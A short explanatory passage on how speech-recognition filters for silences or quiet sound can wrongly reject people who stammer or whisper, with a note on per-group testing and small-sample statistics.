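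A system that treats long silences or irregular rhythm as suspicious may also reject people who stammer, and one that discards quiet or breathy sound may reject people who can only whisper. The correction for the Whisper model's made-up text similarly discarded some real speech. Developers can include such speakers in both training and testing, and report false alarms for each group separately. A small test can easily miss the problem, though. A detector that wrongly rejects 5% of a group's recordings has about a 36% chance of rejecting none in a sample of 20.
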